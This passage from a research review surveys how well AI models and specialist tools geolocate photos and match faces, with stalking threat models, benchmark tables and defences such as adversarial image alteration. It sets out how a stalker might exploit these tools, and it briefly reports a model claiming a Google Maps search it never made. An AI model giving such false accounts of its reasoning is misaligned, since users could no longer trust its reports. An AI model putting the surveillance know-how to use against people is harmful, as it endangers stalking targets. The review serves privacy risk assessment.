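|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRanker | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.3% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 24.3% | – | 24.3% |
| G3 | 24.0% | 18.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 17.2% | – | 17.2% |

GeoRanker lost 20.5 points in all, of which 12.9 come from the photographers. It lost the other 7.6 with the control. Almost all of that loss must come from the missing copies, because random deletions hardly mattered on OSV-5M, where Jiang and colleagues cut a larger share of the data. Removing the copies was enough to shrink GeoRanker's lead over Gemini from 8.3 points to 0.7.

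The 12.9 points are probably an underestimate, because Jiang and colleagues changed only GeoRanker's database, and its networks had already trained on the same Flickr photos. Pinpoint also relied on that collection when it scored 33.0% on this test, so copies of test photos and other pictures by the same photographers probably raised its score too.

General models might benefit from overlap as well, since their developers may have trained them on Flickr photos. Outsiders can't test for this by removing a photographer's photos from Gemini's training data. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues built new test sets, including 220 photos of their own. Jiang and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised coordinates. Gemini placed only 0.55% of the YFCC4k photos within 10 metres, and GPT-6.1-Sol 0.53%, compared with 14.35% for G3 with the original database. The two models evidently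 weren't reproducing memorised coordinates, but they could still have learned from other photos by the same people, which this check would miss.

Im2GPS3k has the advantage that none of its photographers appear in the usual reference data. However, only 198 people took its 2,997 photos, and ten of them took almost a third. These ten averaged about 98 photos each, so a system that is especially accurate in one person's home region could gain around three percentage points. A ranking based on this set alone could easily change if a different 198 people had taken the photos.

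The choice of reference photos affects accuracy on Im2GPS3k even when the reference and test sets have no photographers in common. When Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao (2026), in *GeoSearch*, replaced Flickr reference photos with street-view images, the share of test photos that GeoRanker placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 18.8% to 10.1%. They see this as a sign of leaked test data, because the test photos also come from Flickr. Since the two sets share no photographers, a more likely explanation is that Flickr photos cluster at popular spots, many of which street-view cars do not pass.

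### When the searcher has the target's earlier photos

Separating photographers between the database and the test photos is the right way to test whether a system recognises places, but a stalker doesn't have to keep them separate. An ex-partner may hold years of the target's photos, many with locations attached, and could add them to the database. The overlap would then help the stalker work out where the target's other photos were taken.

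Jiang and colleagues' results show how much it might help to have the photographer's other photos in the database. They left out the exact copies and compared GeoRanker, using its original database, with Gemini on two groups of YFCC4k photos. Within 1 km, GeoRanker led by 6.35 points on the 2,644 photos whose photographer was in the database and trailed by 9.47 points on the 1,425 whose photographer was not. The specialist may well be the better tool for someone who has a collection of the target's photos with known locations, but Gemini is better for a stranger with one picture from a social media account.

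The advantage applies mostly to places where the target has taken photos before. With plain retrieval, the best match for 568 of the 2,644 photos was by the same photographer, and the system placed 78.2% of these within 1 km. When the best match was by someone else, it placed 5.3% within 1 km. A stalker could use the system to learn that the target is back at a familiar café. It would help much less with finding the new flat of someone who has moved away, which is often the location that matters most.

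Gemini also saw only the one photo. A stalker could upload the target's earlier photos and ask Gemini to compare them, so we can't tell from the 6.35 points which tool would do better with the same information. Vision-language models accept several images at once, so this would be simple to test.

Specialist software does have an advantage in processing photos in bulk. Pinpoint takes about 0.1 seconds per photo on a single high-end graphics card, or 27 hours for a million photos, and no outside company can notice or refuse the request. According to Chuzhoy and colleagues, this is about 3,000 times faster than GeoRanker, whose final stage alone took 288 seconds per photo on their hardware. But Le-Duc and colleagues measured 4.48 seconds for GeoRanker on a larger card, which would make Pinpoint about 46 times faster. Chuzhoy and colleagues released their code but kept the trained model private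 because of the risk of surveillance and stalking.

### Reverse image search

Most people who want to locate a photo will never install GeoRanker. They are more likely to try reverse image search, which looks online for copies of the photo and for similar pictures. It works best when the photo, or another of the same scene, is already on the web, so it may find nothing for a snapshot just taken on an ordinary street.

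In June 2025, Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photos, with Google Lens for comparison. Lens did better than most of the models. The exceptions, according to Columbia Journalism Review, were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. The Map Room, a blog about maps, wrote in *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) that these models beat Lens, but "not by much".

Two months later, Bellingcat repeated the trial with 24 models, as GIJN reports. It dropped five photos it had since published, leaving 20. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood, trail or landmark). Google AI Mode, a search product built on a version of Gemini 2.5, came first. It was the only model to recognise the Dutch resort of Noordwijk from a photo of a beach hotel with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most older models had named the Netherlands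 but missed the town, and many chose Scheveningen, a nearby resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes chose a beach in France.

With 20 photos, changing one answer's score from 0 to 10 moves a model's average by half a point, so small differences between models mean little. The scale also doesn't measure distance, so a model that names the right long hiking trail could earn full marks and still be kilometres from the spot.

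GeoSearch, built by Le-Duc and colleagues, adds reverse image search to a general model. It sends the photo to Google Lens and passes text from the top five web pages to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which describes the likely location. The system then converts that description into coordinates. If the web results look unreliable, it uses an existing specialist tool instead. With street-view reference data, GeoSearch placed 23.6% of Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km, compared with 10.1% for GeoRanker alone. Without its own database of located photos, it still reached 22.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the web search. But these photos have been on Flickr for years, and Lens may have found some of the originals along with their captions. Web search would probably help less with new photos. The system's worst failures included photos dominated by people and photos of ordinary vegetation or food.

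Unpublished photos avoid this problem, and Postma and Ramalho used 52 of them in Bellingcat's October 2026 trial. They tested the general models alongside GeoCLIP and GeoSeer, a commercial location service. The best performers were all general models. To separate near misses from hits, they added a logarithmic score in which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. GeoSeer's fast mode declined four of the photos as unsuitable. GeoCLIP is also a fairly weak baseline. It places only 9.6% of YFCC4k photos within 1 km, less than a third of the share GeoRanker places with its original database.

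A smaller trial in November 2026 had a less clear result. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), describes how the outlet's fact-checkers collected ten photos from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, and removed the location data. They tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek, GeoSeer, and Geo-Sleuth. Geo-Sleuth is an open-source tool that runs a reverse image search, compares the candidates with maps and street-view images, and has a language model judge the best few.

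ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km and Geo-Sleuth 0.63 km, compared with 259 km for Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek. ChatGPT and Geo-Sleuth each placed six photos within 1 km and seven within 25 km. Reverse image search gave Geo-Sleuth no visible advantage over ChatGPT, but Geo-Sleuth ran on an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT also searched the web, and for a photo of a Chilean harbour it found a government decree mentioning the town's pier and boathouse.

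GeoSeer came first by total points, however, and Doubao second. The fact-checkers used GeoGuessr's scoring formula, in which precision adds few points but a guess on the wrong continent loses thousands. GeoSeer won by avoiding such mistakes. The fact-checkers treat the results only as a rough guide because they used ten photos with one attempt each. A score of six out of ten has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

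GeoSeer advertises that it places 67% of Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km of their true location, nearly three times GeoSearch's score. The company has not published its method, and it could have included these old public photos in its reference data. On the fact-checkers' new photos, the tool placed far fewer within 1 km than within 25 km.

Before the trial, the fact-checkers had also ranked the ten photos by expected difficulty. They thought a Los Angeles street with a bus stop sign and a landmark building would be the easiest, but it came seventh in total points, mainly because Gemini put it in Japan. All six tools came within 1 km of the correct location for a photo from Spain that 澎湃新闻 had rated as medium difficulty.

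## What everyday photos give away

People post selfies, pictures of their coffee and photos of a new front door, usually without thinking much about the background. Most tests of how well models can work out where a photo was taken use other images, such as Street View scenes and travel photos. The 2025 comparison of 25 models by Grainge and colleagues was an early exception, because one of its four image sets resembles social media posts. Stronger models have since replaced all 25, but the study still shows how much results depend on the kind of photo.

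### Signs, shops and street scenes

GPT-4.1 placed 61% of the social-media-style photos within 1 km. On 500 street-view images from around the world, it placed only 11.6% within 100 km, a much looser threshold. Text probably explains much of the difference. About 85% of the social-media-style photos contain readable words, and a model that can read a restaurant's name may have memorized its location. Grainge and colleagues did not repeat the test with the words blurred, which would have measured how much the text helped.

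The 61% is also less precise than it looks. The set contains 1,000 photos, but the study does not report how many were used. Scores on 1,000 photos would move in steps of 0.1 points, yet all 25 models have whole percentages on this set. Scores on the 500 street-view images move in steps of 0.2 points, as expected. Most likely, the models were tested on only 100 of the social-media-style photos. In that case, the 61% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and GPT-4.1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 56%, is weak evidence that it is better at this task.

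Non-answers also distort the results, and they affect the country scores and the 1 km scores differently. o4-mini had a failure rate of 61%, so if every failure counted as a miss, it could have named the right country at most 39% of the time. Its published score is 72%, so the country scores must either leave out the failures or accept a country named without coordinates. The 1 km scores appear to count failures as misses, so o3, which failed 33% of the time, ranks first of the 25 models at naming countries but thirteenth at placing social-media-style photos within a kilometre.

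Models locate street-view images much more easily when they come from big cities. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) tested models on 300 panoramas from random points within 10 km of the centres of the world's 1,000 most populous cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% within 1 km of their true location and 82% within 25 km. Guessing the centre of the right city would be enough to land within 25 km, but would land within 1 km only about 1% of the time.

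Gemini's errors were mostly very small or very large, with a median of about 1.1 km and a mean of 141 km. Zhang and Cheng suggest that the model depends on finding one decisive clue. Photos in which it mentioned a station or bus stop had the smallest average error, followed by those in which it mentioned text. It mentioned building style for 97% of the photos, so that clue did little to distinguish good guesses from bad ones. However, these clues come from the model's own account of its reasoning, which may be partly invented. Zhang and Cheng say Gemini checked its guesses against Google Maps and Street View, but they don't mention access to either in their description of the test. In the study by Talreja and colleagues, the same model made up a Google Maps search.

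### Photos taken at home

A photo of someone's home can do more harm than one of a city street. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos with iPhones in and around six Californian cities, staging more than 100 of the scenes. Some show an identifiable person in a public place, some show a home or the area right next to it without an identifiable person, and some show a person at home. A separate group shows reflections, for example in the side of a car. In a similar case reported in 2019, a stalker used reflections in a Japanese singer's eyes to work out where she lived.

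Luo and colleagues counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres of the true location, the radius that California's privacy law uses to define sensitive location data. For comparison, they recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. These participants could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of working out where photos were taken. The table shows results for one guess per photo.

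| Who placed the photos | Photos answered | Median error on answered photos | Within 564 m, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o has by far the lowest median error, but only because it answered so few photos. Over the whole set, it was no more likely than the non-experts to give a precise location.

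Gemini 2.5 Pro found the precise location more than three times as often as the non-experts. This comparison doesn't measure uplift, because none of the participants used a model or a specialist tool. People paid by the task may also have spent little time on each photo. The task was easier than a worldwide test, because every photo came from one state and the requested answer format included a US state and ZIP code. The median errors of 4 to 6 km therefore can't be compared with the 37 km that Anthropic reported for photos from every inhabited continent.

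Homes were harder to locate than public places. The average share of precise guesses was 11.1 percentage points lower for photos of homes without a person than for photos of people in public, and a further 2.8 points lower for photos of people at home. The average share was only 3.5% for reflections.

Hiding the house number may not be enough to conceal where a photo was taken. Luo and colleagues took the clues from three models' answers that identified the correct metropolitan area, and used a language model to group them into 102 categories. The most common included architecture, vegetation, the quality of the light, street signs, licence plate designs and rubbish bins.

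### Search and image tools

Many chatbots can now crop and enlarge a photo or search the web for similar pictures. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such tools help a model work out where a photo was taken. Their system estimates how hard a photo will be to locate, then chooses among zooming in on useful details, running a reverse image search and reusing a prompt that worked on similar photos. They compared it with o3, the model it runs on, using 1,000 Flickr photos. The table shows how often each named the right city.

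| Estimated difficulty (photos) | o3 alone | o3 with reverse image search | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (269) | 58.0% | 63.6% | 63.2% |
| Moderate (281) | 30.2% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Difficult (349) | 9.7% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| Very difficult (97) | 8.2% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Across all the photos, o3 alone named the right city for about 28%, and each of the other two versions did so for about 30%, so reverse image search accounts for the whole gain. On the difficult photos, the full system's gain of two percentage points amounts to seven photos.

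Search can also mislead a model. For photos of moderate difficulty, adding reverse image search lowered the share placed in the right country from 60.1% to 50.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to pictures that look similar but show a different place.

The full system's gain came partly from answering more often. On difficult photos, o3 alone answered "unknown" 45.8% of the time and got the country right 35.5% of the time, compared with 22.6% and 40.1% for the full system. Assuming the "unknown" answers named no country, o3 alone was right in about 65% of its other answers and the full system in about 52%. A stalker who can check several candidates might still prefer the full system, because a wrong guess wastes only the time needed to rule it out.

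Zhang and colleagues also tested four models on Luo and colleagues' Californian photos. City-level accuracy was usually below 24%, and the extra tools sometimes lowered it. For example, British-style decorations on an American house could lead a model to place it in Europe. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models on 810 images and similarly found that neither web search nor longer reasoning reliably helped when a picture contained few clues. Scores were also up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others, so a worldwide average can badly misstate the risk to someone in a particular country.

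### Personal facts beyond location

A photo's location can reveal something more sensitive than an address. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mission: Impossible* that it may place someone at a political rally or a particular clinic, and that European data protection law sets strict conditions for handling such information.

Objects in a photo can also suggest facts about their owner, such as an occupation (a uniform on the back of a chair), a health condition (a pill organiser) or a relationship (two toothbrushes). *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), by Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, was the first study of such inferences by vision-language models. It tested seven models on photos in which the clues did not come from a picture of the person. The best model agreed with human annotators 77.6% of the time, and more capable models generally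 did better. The annotators were also judging from clues, however, and might be wrong about someone's income or education.

A model can infer more from an album than from a single photo. If one photo shows a hospital corridor, its owner could be a patient, a visitor or a nurse, but ten photos of the same corridor at night make the nurse more likely. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested this kind of inference on 2,510 photos from 251 people. In its system, a vision-language model extracted details from single photos and connections between them, while a language model directed the questions and combined the answers. The system was 10.8% more accurate than earlier methods, and it outperformed people by 15.0% on abstract traits such as personality. The lead over people is weaker evidence than a similar lead on occupation or health would be, because personality has a less definite right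 answer.

Models can also locate a place more accurately when they have several photos of the area. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models locate 50 sets of three photos taken near one another and used GPT-5.4 to combine the results. The share within 1 km reached up to 33.3%, compared with at most about 21% for single photos in their main tests of homes. The models could use features the three photos shared, such as the style of the buildings. This supports the concern that someone who posts often is easier to find than tests on single photos imply.

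### How much should a model reveal?

Someone posing in front of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas probably doesn't mind if others know where the photo was taken, but a photographer at a protest and the people in the picture may mind a great deal. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) presents VLM-GeoPrivacy, a test built around this difference. The test draws on the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should be passed on only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it.

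The test has 1,200 photos from public collections, selected because they contain something sensitive, such as a person, a protest or a private space. Annotators first answered six questions about each photo. These covered how recognisable the place is, whether the photographer meant to show the place or an activity, whether any faces are visible, how the people relate to the photographer, and whether the photo contains location clues that its owner probably overlooked. The annotators then chose how much an answer to a question about where the photo was taken should reveal: no location, only the city or country, or the exact place. The guidelines called for no location by default if a photo showed a politically sensitive event, an illegal act or a child.

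Two people separately annotated 200 of the photos. Their agreement on the appropriate level was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that trained annotators can apply the guidelines consistently, but the people in the photos might have chosen different levels.

Yang and colleagues then asked 14 models where the photos were taken. The table gives results for four of them. The last column counts refusals as misses.

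| Model | Matched the annotators | Too precise | Not precise enough | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 28.7% |

The best of the 14 models, o3, matched the annotators' choice among the three levels 49.7% of the time. Choosing at random would match them a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 have similar scores but make opposite mistakes. When the annotators wanted no location, GPT-5 gave one 83.5% of the time and Claude did 20.4% of the time.

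When Yang and colleagues listed the three levels and summarised the guidelines, seven of the eight closed models chose the right level more often than in their free answers, with GPT-5 rising to 64.7%. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 4, fell slightly to 47.8%. All six open-weight models did worse, often because they hedged by choosing the city or country. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, fell from 46.8% to 26.8%. Showing GPT-5 three similar photos with the correct decisions also cut its rate of over-precise answers by 24.9%. Part of the problem for models like GPT-5 therefore seems to be that they don't apply norms they can partly recognise, which developers might be able to correct through training.

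Yang and colleagues prefer this kind of judgement to a blanket ban on locating photos or a fixed limit, such as never naming anything more specific than the city. A ban would stop a model from naming a famous landmark, and would hinder journalists checking a video or rescuers looking for a disaster site. A city-level limit would still stop the model from naming the landmark, and would reveal too much about the location of someone in hiding.

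There is still a good case for a ban. The model usually can't tell whether the person asking took the photo or is stalking the person in it, and examining the picture more closely won't settle that. A correct address in the wrong hands may force someone to move, which is worse than the nuisance of a wrong refusal. To weigh the two kinds of mistake using the test results, suppose an over-precise answer is *w* times as bad as an over-cautious one. GPT-5's mistakes then add up to 47.6*w* + 7.1, and Claude's to 11.5*w* + 39.2. Claude's total is lower whenever *w* is above about 0.9, so its caution is the better policy even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

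That calculation applies to photos chosen because they were sensitive. In everyday use, a larger share of questions probably concern landmarks and holiday views, where refusing is unhelpful and protects nobody. A developer could also set a strict rule only for the riskiest photos, such as refusing to locate any photo that shows a home, and let the model use judgement on the rest. The models judged context poorly in this test, so such a rule seems safer for homes than relying on judgement alone.

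A ban in chatbots would not stop everyone who might want to locate photos. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report by the campaign group Privacy International, warns that social media platforms and other companies could make money from locations they infer from users' photos. It also raises concerns about covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, threats aimed at women, and people staying away from protests because a photo could reveal that they were there. Privacy International says most people don't know that widely available AI tools can locate a photo without GPS data, and it calls for common approaches to assessing and governing the risk. The report describes possible harms but doesn't measure how often they occur. It comes from the same UK-funded project as Grainge and colleagues' study, so the two are not independent.

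### Altering the photo before posting

Model refusals can't be the only protection, since determined users can often get round them. People can also change a photo before they post it. The simplest change is to blur the revealing details, but Luo and colleagues found that this still leaves models with other clues.

Zhang and colleagues tried adding a visible notice that prohibited geolocation. The share of photos for which o3 gave no location rose from 33% to 94%, and for their full system it rose from 21% to 84%. However, the notice spoils the picture, and anyone can crop it out. It also leaves the location clues visible, so it works only if the model follows it.

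Wang and colleagues' method, from September 2026, makes changes that are hard to see. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. The method adds some noise to the user's photo and lets the generator rebuild it. At each step, it nudges the image towards one that GeoCLIP, the specialist system from 2023, would place somewhere far away, such as Australia. The quantity it minimises is, in simplified form,

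$$1 - \text{sim}(V(x), L(G')) + \gamma_1 R(x) + \gamma_2 E(x)$$

Here *V*(*x*) is the list of numbers that GeoCLIP produces for the image *x*, and *L*(*G′*) is its list for the false location. The similarity between the two should be as high as possible. *R* penalises visible roughness and *E* penalises changes to the edges of objects. The two γ values set the weight of each penalty.

The method never uses the commercial models that a stalker would likely try, so Wang and colleagues tested whether it also misleads five of them. The table shows the results for Luo and colleagues' photos of people at home.

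| Model | Within 1 km: original | Within 1 km: altered | Within 25 km: original | Within 25 km: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 2.3% | 59.3% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 4.3% | 50.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 18.2% |

The protection clearly carries over to models it was not designed against, and it is strongest at the distance that matters most for finding a home. Refusals don't explain the drop, because GPT-5 answered slightly more often for the altered photos than for the originals. But GPT-5 still came within 25 km for a third of the altered photos, so a photo could still reveal which city someone has fled to. The protection at 25 km is even weaker for photos of homes without people, where the share that GPT-5 located within that distance fell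 only from 78% to 63%.

Wang and colleagues left out photos of people in public places, arguing that models can barely locate them, but Luo and colleagues found that these photos were the easiest to locate. How well the method protects an ordinary selfie in the street is therefore unknown.

Three expert raters gave the altered photos more than 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the originals. For stronger protection, Wang and colleagues also tried repainting revealing parts of the scene, such as houses and plants. In a small test, GPT-5 still named the right country for 80% of the photos for which it gave an answer.

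Shrinking and compressing the photos, as social media sites do, did not weaken the protection much, but software that removes the protective alterations did. Claude Opus 4.5 placed 13.3% of the cleaned photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 0% before cleaning and 23.3% for the originals. Wang and colleagues describe this subset as 150 photos, but most of the scores differ by multiples of 3.3 points, which fits about 30 photos. If so, the 13.3% is four photos.

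The method is also slow. It takes 122 seconds per photo on a high-end graphics card, so a million photos would take one card almost four years. That speed may be acceptable for someone protecting a few pictures, but a large platform would need a much faster version.

Defences of this kind may also become less effective as models improve. GeoShield, a similar method from 2025, reduced the share of photos that GPT-5 located to within 1 km from 19.1% to 10.0%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.5's share only from 19.4% to 17.1%. Wang and colleagues' own tests of single photos include no models released after 2025. A photo can stay online for years, so an alteration made today also has to work against future models.

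## Identifying people by face and body

A photo may reveal where a stranger was, but a stalker usually needs a name to find that person again. Face-matching software is much older than chatbots that accept images, and border agencies, the police and phone makers rely on it. In published tests it beats general models by a wide margin, though those tests mostly leave out the strongest general models. Specialist tools for working out where a photo was taken no longer have such a lead. A chatbot can also sometimes find a name without comparing faces.

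### How face matching works

*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) describes the standard design for face recognition. A neural network turns a face image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Developers train the network on large collections of faces labelled by identity, so that two photos of the same person produce similar vectors even when the lighting or expression differs. The system can then compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which retrieval systems also use to locate photos.

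Suppose the system represented each face with only two numbers. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so their similarity would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity between (3, 4) and (4, −3) would be 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would accept the first pair as the same person and reject the second.

Testers run a system on many pairs and count its mistakes. The false-match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the system wrongly accepts. The true-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it correctly accepts, and the rest of those pairs are misses. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so a true-match rate means little unless the tester also gives the false-match rate. Some studies report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match and miss rates are equal.

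### One pair or a million faces

A phone that unlocks for its owner checks a single pair of faces. A search compares one face with everyone in a gallery, and every comparison is another chance of a mistake. A false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds strict, but in a gallery of a million people it gives, on average,

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 100 \text{ wrong matches.}$$

If the person is in the gallery, the right answer is then one of about 101 candidates. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the average number of wrong matches falls to one. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one wrong match would still be about 63%.

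In practice, false matches are less evenly spread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face-matching software, reports in *FRTE Demographics* that they occur mainly because two people's faces are alike, and that they occur even in flawless images. A gallery full of people of the target's sex, age and region of birth will therefore produce more false matches than expected from the average rate.

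How much these mistakes matter depends on who uses the results. NIST distinguishes automated uses such as aircraft boarding, which need a threshold that makes false alarms rare, from uses such as a police investigation after an event. There, the system can drop the threshold and return a ranked list for a person to check. A stalker would also check the results by hand, so a hundred false matches would matter little if the right face were near the top of the list and the stalker could look through the profiles. However, a wrong choice could lead the stalker to another person's home.

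Specialized face-recognition systems reach very low error rates on good photos. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST results from June 2025. On visa photos, the best system missed 0.07% of true matches at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000. On photos from border kiosks, where subjects were less cooperative, the best system missed 3.38% at a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000. High accuracy is also widespread. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (March 2026) reported that, in a field of more than 350 algorithms, the one ranked 112th on border photos missed only 1.08% of true matches at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

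Searches of large galleries work well too. In 2023, the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a mugshot test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest search test and said it had cut its errors on one type of border search by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Mugshots and visa photos are much easier to match than a candid picture of someone walking past, so these figures are close to the best case.

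### General models on pairs of faces

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested 27 open-weight models on the pair tests that researchers use for specialist face recognition networks. Each model saw two cropped faces and had to answer yes or no to whether they showed the same person. Half of the pairs did, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, which had the best average of the 27, with IResNet-50, a specialist network.

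| Test set | What the pairs show | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary photos from the web | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| CFP-FF | Two frontal views | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| CFP-FP | A frontal view and a profile | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| CPLFW | Different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| CALFW | Different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| AgeDB-30 | Photos 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 81.1% | 97.3% |

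On average, the general model made about seven times as many mistakes as the specialist. The gap was smallest on easy frontal photos and largest on photos taken decades apart. A version of the specialist trained only on synthetic faces still averaged 92.8%.

Nine of the 27 models averaged within half a point of 50%. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored exactly 50.00% on all six sets, as it would if it gave the same answer to every question. Larger models were not always more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 70.3%, while its 7B version averaged 76.6%. FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had trained further on face data, averaged 74.0%, compared with 72.1% for InternVL3-8B.

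A yes/no answer has no threshold to raise, so it can't show how a model would do in a search that tolerates few false matches. Öztürk and colleagues therefore asked nine open-weight models for a score from 0 to 100. They used two datasets, including IJB-C, which often has several photos or video frames of each person. On IJB-C, the best general model was Qwen2-VL-7B, with an equal error rate of 8.54%. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, a search of a million people would give about 85,400 wrong matches and still miss 8.5% of the true ones. Sony and colleagues found that ArcFace, a specialist model, missed 4.9% of true matches on IJB-C at a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, which would give about 100 wrong matches in a search of the same size. The two studies used different samples of pairs, but that can hardly explain a more than 800-fold difference in wrong matches.

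The models' coarse scores add to the problem. Only four of the models gave scores varied enough to reach a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, and even that rate would produce about 1,000 wrong matches when searching a gallery of a million. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B gave only two different scores, and Öztürk and colleagues dropped it from the analysis.

General models are also hard to use for searching because they are slow. A specialist model computes each face's vector once, stores it, and can then quickly compare it with a new face. A general model has to process every pair of images from scratch. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a high-end graphics card to run one model on 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, many of which involved hundreds of image pairs. That is very roughly 0.4 seconds per image pair, and at that rate, searching a million photos for one face would take about five days.

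These mistakes affect some groups more than others. On a set balanced by ethnicity, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that Qwen2-VL-7B was right for 76.7% of the pairs of white faces but 60.4% of the pairs of African faces. The specialist's accuracy stayed between 97.7% and 99.3% for all four groups. On IJB-C, however, white people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models that Öztürk and colleagues analysed. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the photos, so a new model may not share the pattern of an older one.

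### What about the strongest models?

The Idiap tests cover only open-weight models, mostly small ones, because the licences of the face collections did not allow the use of commercial models, as Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel explain. This probably makes general models look weaker than they are. In *Face-Human-Bench* (Qin, Ou and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 85.6% on five kinds of face pair, compared with 72.0% for the best open-weight model. Gemini scored 86% on photos taken at different ages and 90% on different people who look alike, but only 72% on partly covered faces, which were also the hardest kind for the best open-weight models. The scores move in steps of two points, which suggests 50 questions of each kind and a margin of error of about four points for the 85.6% average.

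Gemini 1.5 Pro is long out of date, and there seems to be no comparable public test of the leading models of late 2026 on faces. The closest studies are *SLAPBench* (2026), which tests models including Claude Opus 4.8 on four-finger fingerprints, and *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026), which compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with specialist methods at recognizing people by the lines on their foreheads. Neither provides much evidence about whole faces. Models quickly got better at working out where photos were taken between 2025 and 2026, and they may have improved at matching faces too, so the results for older models are weak evidence about what a current chatbot can do.

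### Infrared and thermal cameras

Cameras that work in the dark often record infrared light, while the photo of a known person is usually an ordinary colour picture. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2026) tests whether nine open-weight general models can match the two, using 1,000 pairs of the same person and 1,000 pairs of different people from each of several collections. It also tests two specialist models: EdgeFace, trained only on ordinary photos, and xEdgeFace, a version adapted for other kinds of camera. The table shows true-match rates at a false-match rate of 1% on a collection with 51 people.

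| Ordinary photo matched with | Qwen3-VL-8B | EdgeFace | xEdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared image | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Short-wave infrared image | 13.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Thermal image | 4.0% | 30.3% | 82.0% |

Near-infrared images look much like black-and-white photos, and Qwen3-VL-8B handled them fairly well. Thermal images show heat and look unlike anything in most training data. No general model found more than 9.4% of the true thermal matches at this threshold. Even EdgeFace had trouble with them, so specialized models also need training suited to thermal images.

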